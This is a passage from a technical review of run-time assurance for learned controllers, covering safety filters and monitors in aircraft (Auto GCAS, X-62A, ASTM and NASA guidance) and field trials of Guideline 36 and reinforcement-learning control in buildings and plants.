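$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{des} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

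where $U$ contains the commands that the aircraft can carry out and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The constraint lets $h$ fall, but ever more slowly as the aircraft nears the edge, where it may not fall at all.

For the drone, with $d$ the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed, one can use $h = 8d - v^2$, which is zero when the stopping distance equals the distance left. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the constraint becomes

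$$u \le \frac{\gamma(8d - v^2)}{2v} - 4.$$

The table gives the acceleration that reaches the motors if the drone is flying at 20 m/s and the learned controller commands +2 m/s². The values do not account for delays.

| Distance to wall | Switch | Filter, γ = 2 | Filter, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| 80 m | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| 60 m | +2 | 0 | −3 |
| 50 m | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A small γ makes the intervention early and gentle, while a large γ lets the learned controller run unmodified for longer. The settings in all three columns prevent the collision if the model is accurate.

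Finding $h$ is difficult because a permitted command must exist everywhere in the safe set, and when several limits apply, a single command must satisfy them all. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe set the key challenge of the method. Filtering also needs derivatives and more computing power, which older flight computers may not have.

### What ASTM and NASA require

The standards organisation ASTM International turned the switching arrangement into an aviation standard, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring an unproven function at design time. Besides the monitor, the switch and the backup, which ASTM calls a recovery function, the standard specifies an input manager that checks data before the trusted parts use them. The worked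 examples include a machine-learning autopilot and neural-network flight control.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the thinking behind this edition, which they helped draft. Aviation grades functions from level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. If the learned function does a level A job, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet level A. The designer then checks whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe in every condition where the learned function is meant to operate. If either is missing for a condition, the designer must build it or bar the learned function from operating in that condition.

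NASA's guidance comes from Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*. Their main requirements for the two trusted parts are these:

| | Monitor | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Works in all foreseeable operating conditions | The same |
| Independence | Survives whatever makes the learned function fail | The same |
| Readiness | Confirms that its inputs are valid and detects trouble in time | Is available at a level that matches the risk |
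| Evidence | Precise specification, traceable to system requirements and safety analysis | Verified as safe from any viable state in which the monitor may call on it |

The requirement in the independence row is easy to violate by accident. If a network and its monitor both rely on one camera, a dirty lens can cause errors in both at once.

Brat and Pai disagree with ASTM about whether the learned function itself needs traditional assurance. ASTM lets designers use functions that have not gone through it, but warns them not to use run-time assurance to excuse poor design. Brat and Pai keep the ordinary assurance obligations because interactions between the parts can create hazards. They add that machine learning poses assurance problems that run-time assurance does not resolve.

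### A proof that leaves the learned part open

In 2024 NASA researchers proved the switching argument in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, treat the learned controller as a black box. Let $S$ be the safety property, $M$ the condition under which the learned controller may keep control, and $G$ a condition from which the backup can cope. The whole system keeps $S$ forever if an engineer can show that

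- at the start, $S$ holds, and so does $M$ or $G$
- between two checks the learned controller cannot break $S$, and at the end of each interval $M$ or $G$ holds
- from any state in $G$, the backup keeps $S$ however long it runs.

Showing the middle condition requires some bound on what the controller can do between checks, so the controller is not a complete black box. In the researchers' examples, this bound is a maximum speed.

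In one example, a fixed-wing drone must stay inside a circular airspace. The learned controller may fly it within an inner circle, and the surrounding ring gives the backup controller room to turn the drone round and head for the centre. The ring must be at least $\tau\sqrt{V_x^2 + V_y^2} + 2R$ wide, where $\tau$ is the longest time between checks, $V_x$ and $V_y$ are the top speeds in the two directions and $R$ is the largest turning radius. With both top speeds at 20 m/s, a check every 0.5 seconds and a turn rate of 0.2 radians a second, the minimum width is 297 metres, of which 14 metres are due to the delay between checks. The model does not include wind, which could carry the drone outwards while it turns.

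In another example, a drone must stay more than a distance $D$ behind a leader. Let $\Delta V$ be the largest possible difference in speed, $A$ the follower's braking, and $\tau$ the time before the monitor reacts. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by $\Delta V\tau$ before the monitor reacts and by $\Delta V^2/2A$ during braking. With $D$ at 20 metres, $\Delta V$ at 10 m/s, $A$ at 2 m/s² and $\tau$ at 0.5 seconds, the backup must take over when the gap is 50 metres. The threshold printed in the paper simplifies to $D + \Delta V^2/2A - A\tau^2/2$, which gives 44.75 metres. This threshold shrinks as the monitor gets slower, which cannot be right. The proof files may not contain the error, but an engineer who copied the printed formula would build a monitor that intervenes too late.

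In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) assessed a filtered neural-network controller against sections 14 and 15 of MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. They found that a complex network could not readily meet two of the criteria by the listed methods. Criterion 14.3.3 calls for an evaluation of how software contributes to hazards, and 15.2.3 calls for a plan to verify all the system's functions. Nobody can test such a network completely, so they proposed a structured argument that the filter blocks every command that would break a safety constraint. The evidence for this argument includes reviewed models of the vehicle and of disturbances, a checked derivation of each $h$, and simulations of extreme cases.

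They consider the argument sufficient for 15.2.3 but only partly sufficient for 14.3.3, because it covers only hazards for which someone has written a constraint. The work is an analysis on paper, and no authority has ruled on the argument.

### A taxiing network with poor training

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presented a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. A neural network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the estimate guided the steering. The aircraft had to stay on the pavement and avoid needless stops on the runway.

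Conventional programs also estimated the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. One used GPS velocity, another used ordinary image processing, and a fallback used acceleration measurements when both were unavailable. A selector picked the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager used that estimate to predict where the aircraft would end up if it braked, and ordered normal speed, slow or halt. Engineers had generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

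The researchers deliberately trained two networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, when shadows fall differently, and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs, the distances from the centreline, or whether the tests used a real aircraft, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement can work but not how reliably.

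The backup here did little more than brake, which suits taxiing because a stationary aircraft is usually safe. The slow command also helps because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some full stops.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence from regular service comes from a system in which the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with stored terrain heights. If the predicted path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then releases control once the aircraft is clear.

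Hobbs and colleagues describe one save over Arizona in May 2016. A student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called "two recover" three times over the radio. The system took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. They put collision prevention last because pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single false pull-up would probably make them do so. To find out when an intervention counts as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before the last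 moment at which a pull-up would clear the ground. An aircraft descending at 900 feet a second, roughly the student's rate, loses 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

The recovery is wholly conventional, and pilots trusted it partly because it resembles what they learn to do. It doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack or when a supporting subsystem has failed. These gaps are acceptable with a human in the cockpit, because the pilot is presumably alert during a landing. If a learned pilot replaced the human, ASTM's coverage rule would require another monitor and backup for each gap, or a ban on operating in those conditions. The record of Auto GCAS therefore supports the architecture for one hazard, but provides little evidence about bounding a learned controller throughout a flight.

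### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft and to test new control software. In December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, learned pilots flew it for more than 17 hours. They had been trained largely by reinforcement learning in simulators. In September 2023 a learned pilot flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, but DARPA did not publish who won. According to its April 2024 announcement, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

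The learned controllers issued the kind of commands a human pilot gives, and the aircraft's conventional flight control software turned these into movements of the control surfaces. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the learned controllers at any moment. The X-62A also has automatic trips that end an experiment and return the aircraft to ordinary F-16 control when it leaves preset limits.

DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to use the disconnect switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging about the learned pilots, but it means the backup was not tested against a serious mistake by one of them. The sample is also small, since the programme had made only 21 test flights by then. Even if none of those flights had needed an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13 percent of flights, at 95 percent confidence. By comparison, airliner designers must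 show that a catastrophic failure is rarer than about one in a billion flight hours.

Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the same 21 flights. Run-time assurance is practical for such frequent changes because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification each time they change the untrusted controller, provided the monitor and backup stay the same. At 1,200 miles an hour, though, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second, so a safety pilot who waits to see whether a pass is going wrong may have no time to correct it.

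### Envelope limits and flying qualities as specifications

The trials use limits to stop a learned function from doing harm. A stronger use of limits would be to specify a learned control law, and aviation has two kinds of written criteria that might work for this.

Envelope limits are the easier kind. A statement such as $G\,(|\text{angle of attack}| \le 15°)$ is a property like those of trim and respond, and it applies to a network as well as to a conventional law. But if an aircraft's angle of attack is 14 degrees and rising by 20 degrees a second, it will exceed the limit in a twentieth of a second. A monitor therefore has to combine the angle with its rate of change, and deciding how to combine them requires a model of the aircraft.

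In *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, presented at the EuroGNC conference in May 2026, Antonakis and Kraïem tried to protect the flight envelope without stated limits. They trained a small network on 362 seconds of flight recordings to predict the motion of a simulated aerobatic aircraft. Such a network's uncertainty grows quickly outside its training data, so they used that growth to mark the boundary. Ten times a second, their program predicted the next four seconds of flight and added corrections to the pilot's commands to keep the uncertainty low.

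The researchers tested the method on four recorded sequences. It changed almost nothing in the one with gentle flight. In the other three, which had led to stalls with angles of attack as high as 50 degrees, it kept the angle of attack and sideslip below 15 degrees. The result is impressive for so little data, but the researchers left a formal stability check for later work. They acknowledge that the lack of theoretical guarantees currently keeps such methods out of industrial use.

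This kind of boundary marks the conditions that the training data cover well, and those conditions are not always safe. The training flights included deliberate stalls, with angles of attack above 100 degrees. If engineers recorded many more stalls, the network's uncertainty about them would fall, and the protection might then permit them. The researchers present the automatic adjustment to new data as an advantage for test flying, but for an inspector it means that the limit moves whenever someone retrains the network. Antonakis and Kraïem did not need a written limit to design the protection, but they used one to check it, judging success by whether the aircraft stayed within 15 degrees. They also describe a 2025 study in which Johannes Autenrieb used a filter to enforce explicit limits on the angle of attack, load factor and control movements of a simulated missile.

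Flying-quality criteria concern how an aircraft responds to its pilot. One long-used US military specification requires, for demanding tasks, that the damping ratio of the aircraft's quick pitching oscillation lie between 0.35 and 1.30. At zero the oscillation would never die out, and well above 1 the response becomes sluggish. Testers can also measure this ratio for a learned control law by applying a small stick movement and fitting a simple linear model to the response, but the result describes only small movements at that speed and altitude. A conventional law usually changes smoothly between tested conditions, whereas a network may respond well to a small input and abruptly to a slightly larger one. The criteria are still useful tests of a learned law, but passing them at a few hundred points is weaker evidence than it would be for a conventional law. Envelope limits are better suited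 to proof and to monitoring in flight.

### Is the monitor any easier to verify?

Cofer raised the main objection to run-time assurance in his own presentation. He asked whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. If they cannot, run-time assurance only shifts the difficulty of verification from the learned component to the monitors and backups.

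Hobbs and colleagues reply that ensuring safety is a smaller task than achieving performance. A monitor for Auto GCAS doesn't have to encode how to win a dogfight, so it doesn't grow as the pilot's tactics become more complicated. Brat and Pai add that the backup has to keep the aircraft safe but need not complete the mission.

Designers can also use an unverified backup. Before the learned controller's next command takes effect, the backup proposes an escape path, and a simple program checks that the path stays within limits and ends somewhere safe, such as a holding circle. If the backup fails to find a new path, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. Checking a path is much easier than proving that a planner always finds one, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. The checker still relies on a correct model of the aircraft and correct sensor data.

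These replies work well for hazards with one simple escape, such as braking on a taxiway or pulling up to avoid the ground, but they are weaker for perception. In the taxiing demonstration, GPS was the preferred source for the monitor, and a GPS estimate good enough to judge the network might also be good enough to steer by. But a monitor can use a coarser estimate than steering requires, because it only has to detect that the aircraft is nearing the edge. If there is no independent source, as with a camera that looks for people on a landing site, the monitor may need to solve the same recognition problem as the network.

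Handling several hazards at once is also difficult. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and about to leave its permitted airspace, and the best escape from one can worsen the other. Separate monitors are easier to verify, but the switch must then choose between them, so much of the difficulty is in designing the switch. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and accepts that the aircraft may cross the airspace boundary. A single system that considers all the hazards together can find better escapes, but it requires considerably more resources.

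### Where the regulators stand

No authority has yet adopted a finished standard for certifying learned functions in aircraft. The main candidate is a joint document that the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324. Damour and colleagues' successors were already writing their argument to fit it. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, the committee had about 1,800 comments to address from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

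The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Applicants will not be able to use it for functions above level C, meaning those whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A monitor and backup of a higher level might let an applicant assign the learned part to level C, though Brat and Pai's position suggests that regulators would still want evidence about the network itself.

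The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). A further proposal is to bring this general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation, and was planned for 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026 EASA also published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning. EASA wants the amount of evidence to increase with the safety risk and with how much the system is relied on, and it rejects lowering safety expectations for AI.

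The FAA has so far set out mainly principles rather than detailed requirements. According to its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the agency's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt and may lose its original safety as it does. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, assesses run-time assurance among other methods but still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. A companion in the same library, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), tries out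 a structured safety argument on a level A function, a higher level than the first issue of ED-324 will allow.

The first issue of ED-324 could apply to a network trained to reproduce codified logic, such as a table or an existing control law, because the network learns from examples with known answers. Its assurance level would also have to be low enough. Controllers that find their own behaviour by reinforcement learning, as the X-62A's AI pilots largely did, will not be covered until a later issue. EUROCAE plans to publish its analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning in June 2027.

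## Field trials: buildings and industrial plants

Field trials in buildings and plants can run for much longer than test flights, sometimes for a year. But their results are harder to interpret than simulation results, because nobody can repeat the same week of weather with a different controller.

### Three controllers in one building

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has run one of the few direct field comparisons between Guideline 36 and a learned controller. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (Yoon, Amasyali and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of conventional control, Guideline 36 control and a controller trained by reinforcement learning in the laboratory's commercial test building.

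*Implementation of ASHRAE Guideline 36 Control Logic* (Yoon, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how a laboratory installed the guideline's logic in an unoccupied two-storey building, where lights, humidifiers and heaters simulate the occupants. A rooftop unit supplies air to ten zones, each with an electric heater in its zone box. A Python program outside the building's automation system read the sensors, calculated commands and wrote them back over the network. It reset the supply-air temperature and controlled the zone boxes, but it did not send a duct-pressure setpoint.

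The energy results look like this if conventional control counts as 100:

| Controller | Field tests, hourly average | Calibrated model, whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100 | 100 |
| Guideline 36 | 55 | 58 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34 | 46 |

Yoon and colleagues regard the model as confirming the field savings, but the two agree closely only for Guideline 36, where they are within three percentage points of each other. The learned controller used 38 percent less energy than Guideline 36 in the field and only 21 percent less in the model. Either conditions favoured the learned controller during its own test, or the model leaves out something that helped it in the field.

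Weather alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose a building's heating energy is proportional to the difference between 20°C and the outdoor temperature, and three identical controllers each run for a different week. If it is 2°C outside in the first week, 8°C in the second and 12°C in the third, the second controller appears to save 33 percent compared with the first, and the third 56 percent. Dividing each week's energy by its temperature difference would remove this error, but not the effects of sunshine, wind or heat stored in the walls.

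Stored heat affects results most in short tests. A controller that lets rooms cool down at night draws on heat that the previous controller supplied, and the next controller has to replace it. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* that this is why short trials report larger savings. They reviewed 104 papers on field tests, 16 of which involved reinforcement learning. Most of the others used model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the building. In commercial buildings, the average energy saving was 41 percent in tests shorter than a week and 15 percent in longer ones, although only four short tests remained after they excluded those with other weaknesses.

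The reviewers recommend comparing a controller with a measured baseline, controlling the whole building or accounting for heat from neighbouring rooms, and testing for at least a week and preferably a month. By these criteria, 71 percent of the papers used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. Only 9 percent reported confidence intervals.

The Oak Ridge tests meet the first two criteria, since they used a measured baseline and a whole building. The third can be hard to meet, as the laboratory's first trials of its Guideline 36 program show. These trials took place in March and April 2022 and ran for about 157 hours, just under a week, split into five stretches. The team also raised the heating setpoint from 21°C to 23.9°C and then to 26.7°C, because the weather was too mild to test the heating logic fully. That was sensible for checking that the program worked, but an energy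 comparison would need the same setpoints throughout.

Three separate test periods can show that each controller can run the equipment, and they can reveal a very large saving, but they are weak evidence of how much two good controllers differ. A better design would alternate the controllers every few days in random order for several months and discard the data from the first day or two after each change. The comparison should also include comfort, because a controller can save energy by letting rooms drift further from their setpoints, and the main published results cover energy, supply temperatures and airflows.

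Other learned controllers have saved much less than 66 percent in longer trials. Khabbazi and colleagues list a year-long test in a three-storey building in Nashville that saved 13 to 14 percent, and a 90-day test at two American sites that saved 9 to 13 percent. The baselines differ, so these figures don't contradict the Oak Ridge result, but they are a better guide to what an owner can expect.

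### How Guideline 36 itself performs

In *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues collected results from 17 buildings where contractors reprogrammed the air handlers with parts of Guideline 36. HVAC savings ranged from 2 to 49 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The companies and research projects that did the work supplied the figures, which Deshpande and colleagues did not independently assess.

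Even the median saving depends on what counts as Guideline 36, because most sites used only some of its sequences. Buildings that reset only the duct pressure had a median saving of 25 percent, compared with 19 percent for those that also reset the supply-air temperature. The second measure is unlikely to have reduced the saving. Deshpande and colleagues point out that the pressure-only sites used a variant of trim and respond with several step sizes. Another likely reason for the difference is that five sites supplied data only on fan energy, so their percentages seem to describe savings in fan energy rather than in all HVAC energy.

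Zhou reports in *The State of ASHRAE Guideline 36* that California's field demonstrations saved 11 to 35 percent of whole-building electricity. Those projects had experienced contractors, thorough commissioning (testing and adjusting a system before handing it over) and engineers who oversaw the design.

*Field Demonstration of ASHRAE Guideline 36 High-Performance Sequences of Operation* (Zhou, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) covers two libraries in Minnesota. One of them, Champlin Library, is a single-storey building of about 790 square metres with one air handler and seven zone boxes. Its owner hired a controls contractor but no design engineer. In the year after the retrofit, the building's weather-adjusted electricity use rose by 2.8 percent (1,812 kWh) and its gas use by 13.7 percent (567 therms). The extra gas contained about nine times as much energy as the extra electricity.

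These figures are highly uncertain and cover the whole building, so the increase may have nothing to do with the HVAC system. But Zhou identifies several faults in the retrofit that could have raised energy use. The contractor programmed most of the sequences but never enabled or properly tuned the setback and warm-up modes, which save energy when the building is empty. The supply-air temperature reset worked in summer but failed in winter, mainly because the heaters in the zone boxes had been too weak since before the retrofit, so operators had to send air as warm as 32°C from the central unit.

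At the second site, the George Latimer Central Library in St. Paul, an energy consultant judged Guideline 36 too complex and specified a simpler sequence. Over seven months, supply-fan energy rose by 16 percent and return-fan energy by 104 percent, while mechanical faults remained unresolved. These results therefore provide no evidence about how Guideline 36 performs, even though the project carried the guideline's name.

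### One sequence, six results

Even a correctly programmed sequence can perform very differently depending on the sensors and control loops around it. In *Unveiling the Role of Deployment in the Performance of ASHRAE Guideline 36*, Huang, Yoon and colleagues (2024) simulated the Oak Ridge building for a year in six cases, all using the same supply-air temperature reset with the same parameters. The zone temperature sensors were accurate, read 1°C too high or read 1°C too low. For each sensor condition, the loops that control the zone boxes worked either ideally or poorly.

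Compared with a fixed supply temperature of 12.8°C, energy savings ranged from 14 to 36 percent, and peak power ranged from 25 percent lower to 75 percent higher. The researchers advise treating the peaks as qualitative because the simulation's one-minute steps can exaggerate oscillations.

Sensors that read too high increased the energy saving. This building needs heating most of the time, even on summer nights, because it is empty and its equipment is oversized. If a sensor reads 20°C in a room that is at 19°C, the heater stops too early, which saves electricity but leaves the room cold. Comparing only energy use would therefore favor the building with faulty sensors, and could also overrate a learned controller that relied on the same sensors.

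"Guideline 36" therefore becomes a definite reference only when an engineer specifies the edition, the parameter values, the equipment and the condition of the sensors and local loops. At Oak Ridge, for example, the supply-air setpoint may not exceed 18°C. An engineer could turn this limit into a property and build a shield that enforces it on a learned controller. At Champlin Library, however, the rooms needed warmer supply air in January because the heaters in the boxes were too weak to make up the difference. The shield would block that air, even though the learned controller would be right to exceed the limit in that building.

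Implementation documents can introduce their own errors. The 2022 Oak Ridge report describes an outdoor reset with a supply temperature of 18°C when it is colder than 16°C outside and 12°C when it is warmer than 21°C. Between those points, the report describes the supply temperature as rising with the outdoor temperature, when it should fall. A program that followed this description literally would drop the supply temperature from 18 to 12°C when the outdoor temperature reached 16°C, raise it back to 18°C as the outdoor temperature approached 21°C, and then drop it to 12°C again. The measured temperatures followed the guideline's diagram, so the mistake was only in the description, but a reference implementation built from that description would reproduce it.

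### Learned controllers under conventional limits

The best-known deployment of learned control began at Google in 2016, when its subsidiary DeepMind had neural networks recommend cooling settings to data-centre operators. In August 2018 the companies announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted energy use under different combinations of actions, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met a list of safety constraints.

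Google and DeepMind described several layers of protection. The system discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently. It checked the action it chose against limits that operators had deliberately set narrower than the equipment required, and the data centre's own control system checked the action again before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary rules and heuristics then took over, which makes this run-time assurance with the conventional sequence as the backup controller.

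The companies reported average savings of about 30 percent, up from 12 percent when direct control began nine months earlier. Some of the savings came from behaviour that the operators had not programmed, such as making unusually cold water in winter, when that takes little energy. A test that required close agreement with the old rules would have rejected this behaviour. The companies did not say in the announcement how often either check rejected a command or operators took back control, so outsiders cannot tell how many mistakes the limits prevented.

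Amazon's deployment is much larger, with learned control of outdoor-air economizers on more than 10,000 rooftop units at over 200 sites. *Deploying reinforcement learning based economizer optimization at scale* criticises the usual practice of relying on static ASHRAE guidelines, which ignore the conditions of individual buildings. Champlin Library supports this criticism, but adapting controllers to each building also makes them harder to check. No single reference output is correct for all 10,000 adapted controllers, but a property such as "the outdoor-air damper closes when the coil is about to freeze" can still apply to every unit that has a coil at risk.

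Controllers can also issue different commands and still give similar results. BERL's *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* describes four learned controllers, each trained on a different model of the same house. The models' heat losses differed by roughly 30 percent. In the real house, all four controllers kept the temperature within 1°C of the setpoint. An engineer could accept all four based on temperature, but could infer little from that result about energy use or equipment wear.

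Industrial plants have fewer public examples. In early 2022 the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run part of a distillation process in Japan for 35 days. It set valves that operators had adjusted by hand because conventional control loops could not handle the task. The controller had to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level and maintain product quality while using as much waste heat as possible. The engineers trained it in a plant simulator and reviewed its behaviour before connecting it to the plant.

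The plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in March 2023, after about a year of use. Yokogawa reported that steam consumption and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions were about 40 percent lower than under manual control. Because the comparison is with human operators, it doesn't show whether the controller would beat a well-designed control sequence. Engineers sometimes use learning where no adequate sequence exists, as they did here, and then only the surrounding limits and interlocks can serve as a specification. In 2025 Yokogawa reported that several of its learned controllers were running acid-gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Like Google, the company has published savings but no count of interventions.

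Neubauer and colleagues showed in their review that language-model agents have a much shorter record in the field. Many building companies now offer assistants that answer questions about equipment or suggest changes, but it is easier to limit the effects of an assistant whose advice a technician can ignore than those of one that writes setpoints.

A learned or language-model controller usually reaches a building through the same network connection as any other external program, and whether the limits hold depends on how that connection is set up. The Oak Ridge team found that the automation system would not accept an airflow setpoint from outside, so it wrote the desired airflow into both the minimum and the maximum limit of each zone box, which forced the box to that airflow. This worked well in an experiment, but limits that a learned controller can rewrite do not restrain it, so an engineer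 should check write permissions before relying on a clipping rule.

A trusted sequence can also run over the same kind of connection. ETCC's *ASHRAE Guideline 36 Open Source Supervisory Control Technology Development and Demonstration* describes a project that ran Guideline 36 sequences on one chilled-water plant and two hot-water plants in existing buildings. Zhou reports that the sequences were written in CDL and that the tests showed savings of 19 percent at the chilled-water plant and 4 to 10 percent at the hot-water plants. An owner could run such a sequence beside a learned controller, record what the sequence would have done, and switch to it when a monitor detects a problem.

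### Checking recorded operation

Engineers can use a running controller's recorded data to check whether it obeys a codified rule. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory publishes ConStrain, an open-source library for such checks. An engineer links each variable in a rule to a column of recorded or simulated data, and the library evaluates the rule. Many of its rules come from Guideline 36 and from ASHRAE Standard 90.1, an energy standard that many building codes rely on. The laboratory designed ConStrain for conventional controls, but the check uses only recorded values, so it works just as well for a neural network or a language model.

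One rule from Standard 90.1 requires certain systems to reset their supply-air temperature by at least a quarter of the difference between the design supply temperature and the design room temperature. Let $s$ be the recorded supply-air setpoint and $T_{room}$ the design room temperature. If the lowest recorded setpoint stands in for the design supply temperature, the check is

$$\max(s) - \min(s) \;\ge\; 0.25\,\big(T_{room} - \min(s)\big).$$

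Here is how four invented controllers would fare with a room temperature of 24°C:

| Controller | Lowest setpoint | Highest setpoint | Range | Required range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline 36 reset | 12°C | 18°C | 6°C | 3°C | Pass |
| Fixed temperature | 13°C | 13°C | 0°C | 2.75°C | Fail |
| Learned, cautious | 14°C | 16°C | 2°C | 2.5°C | Fail |
| Very warm air in winter, as at Champlin | 13°C | 32°C | 19°C | 2.75°C | Pass |

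The last row shows that a pass can mean little, because the rule requires the setpoint to move far enough but not at the right time or in the right direction. A controller that sent its warmest air on the hottest afternoon would also pass. The learned controller in the third row fails, although it might use less energy than the others.

The recording also has to include mild weather before the engineer can treat a failure as a fault. With the Oak Ridge settings, Guideline 36 holds the supply air at 12°C whenever the outdoor air is above 21°C. In a hot July with warm nights, the setpoint would never move, so a correct program would fail.

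A rule that applies only under certain conditions needs a third possible result, "untested", besides pass and fail. For example, summer data cannot show whether a controller follows a rule for when the supply air falls close to freezing. Counting that rule as passed would be the same mistake as accepting the PLC property about an alarm that can never sound. For a learned controller, the list of untested rules may be the most useful part of the result, because the engineer can use it to decide which conditions to create in a simulator or a supervised test.

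The system must also record data often enough to show what the controller did. The Oak Ridge report warns that it is difficult to check whether a controller works as intended if it acts every 30 seconds but the system records data once a minute. If a fan speeds up and slows down between two records, the data won't show the change. Recorded data also reveal a violation only after it has happened. That is acceptable for an energy rule that someone reviews each month, but freeze protection and interlocks have to act while the equipment is running.

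### Advice and standards for industrial plants

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand AI's particular risks, use it only where the benefit justifies those risks, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes. They say large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

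This advice fits a setup where a learned controller proposes commands and a conventional interlock can override them. It also covers a threat that most building trials leave out. An attacker who takes over the learned controller can choose the most harmful sequence of permitted commands, which a controller that merely makes mistakes might never produce. Limits tested only against the controller's normal behaviour protect poorly against such an attacker. The proof of the motor interlock still holds in this case, unless the attacker can bypass or change the PLC program.

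Functional-safety standards, which cover systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, still offer little support for using learned software in a safety function. The main standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Its 2010 edition addresses AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and does not recommend that technique at level 2 or above. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, discusses AI in more detail. It distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that is separate enough to have no effect on one, and it suggests methods without setting binding requirements. Standards committees have been developing a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

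A learned controller outside the safety function can still affect safety by making the plant need that function more often. Suppose an automatic trip that prevents a tank from overflowing fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If operators let the level get high enough to need the trip once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years. If a learned controller does so once a year, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years with the same trip. The owner therefore needs the intervention counts that Google and Yokogawa have not published, to judge the controller and to recalculate whether the existing protection is still good enough.

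## Accident and defect reports: when the codified logic was itself at fault

A learned controller that runs behind an interlock or hands over to a backup is only as safe as the conventional logic in that interlock or backup. Faults in such logic can survive careful review, as the counterexamples in run 13 of the ACAS X table showed. Investigators have traced two such faults in airliners in great detail, and there were less serious ones in the history of Guideline 36.

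### Qantas Flight 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

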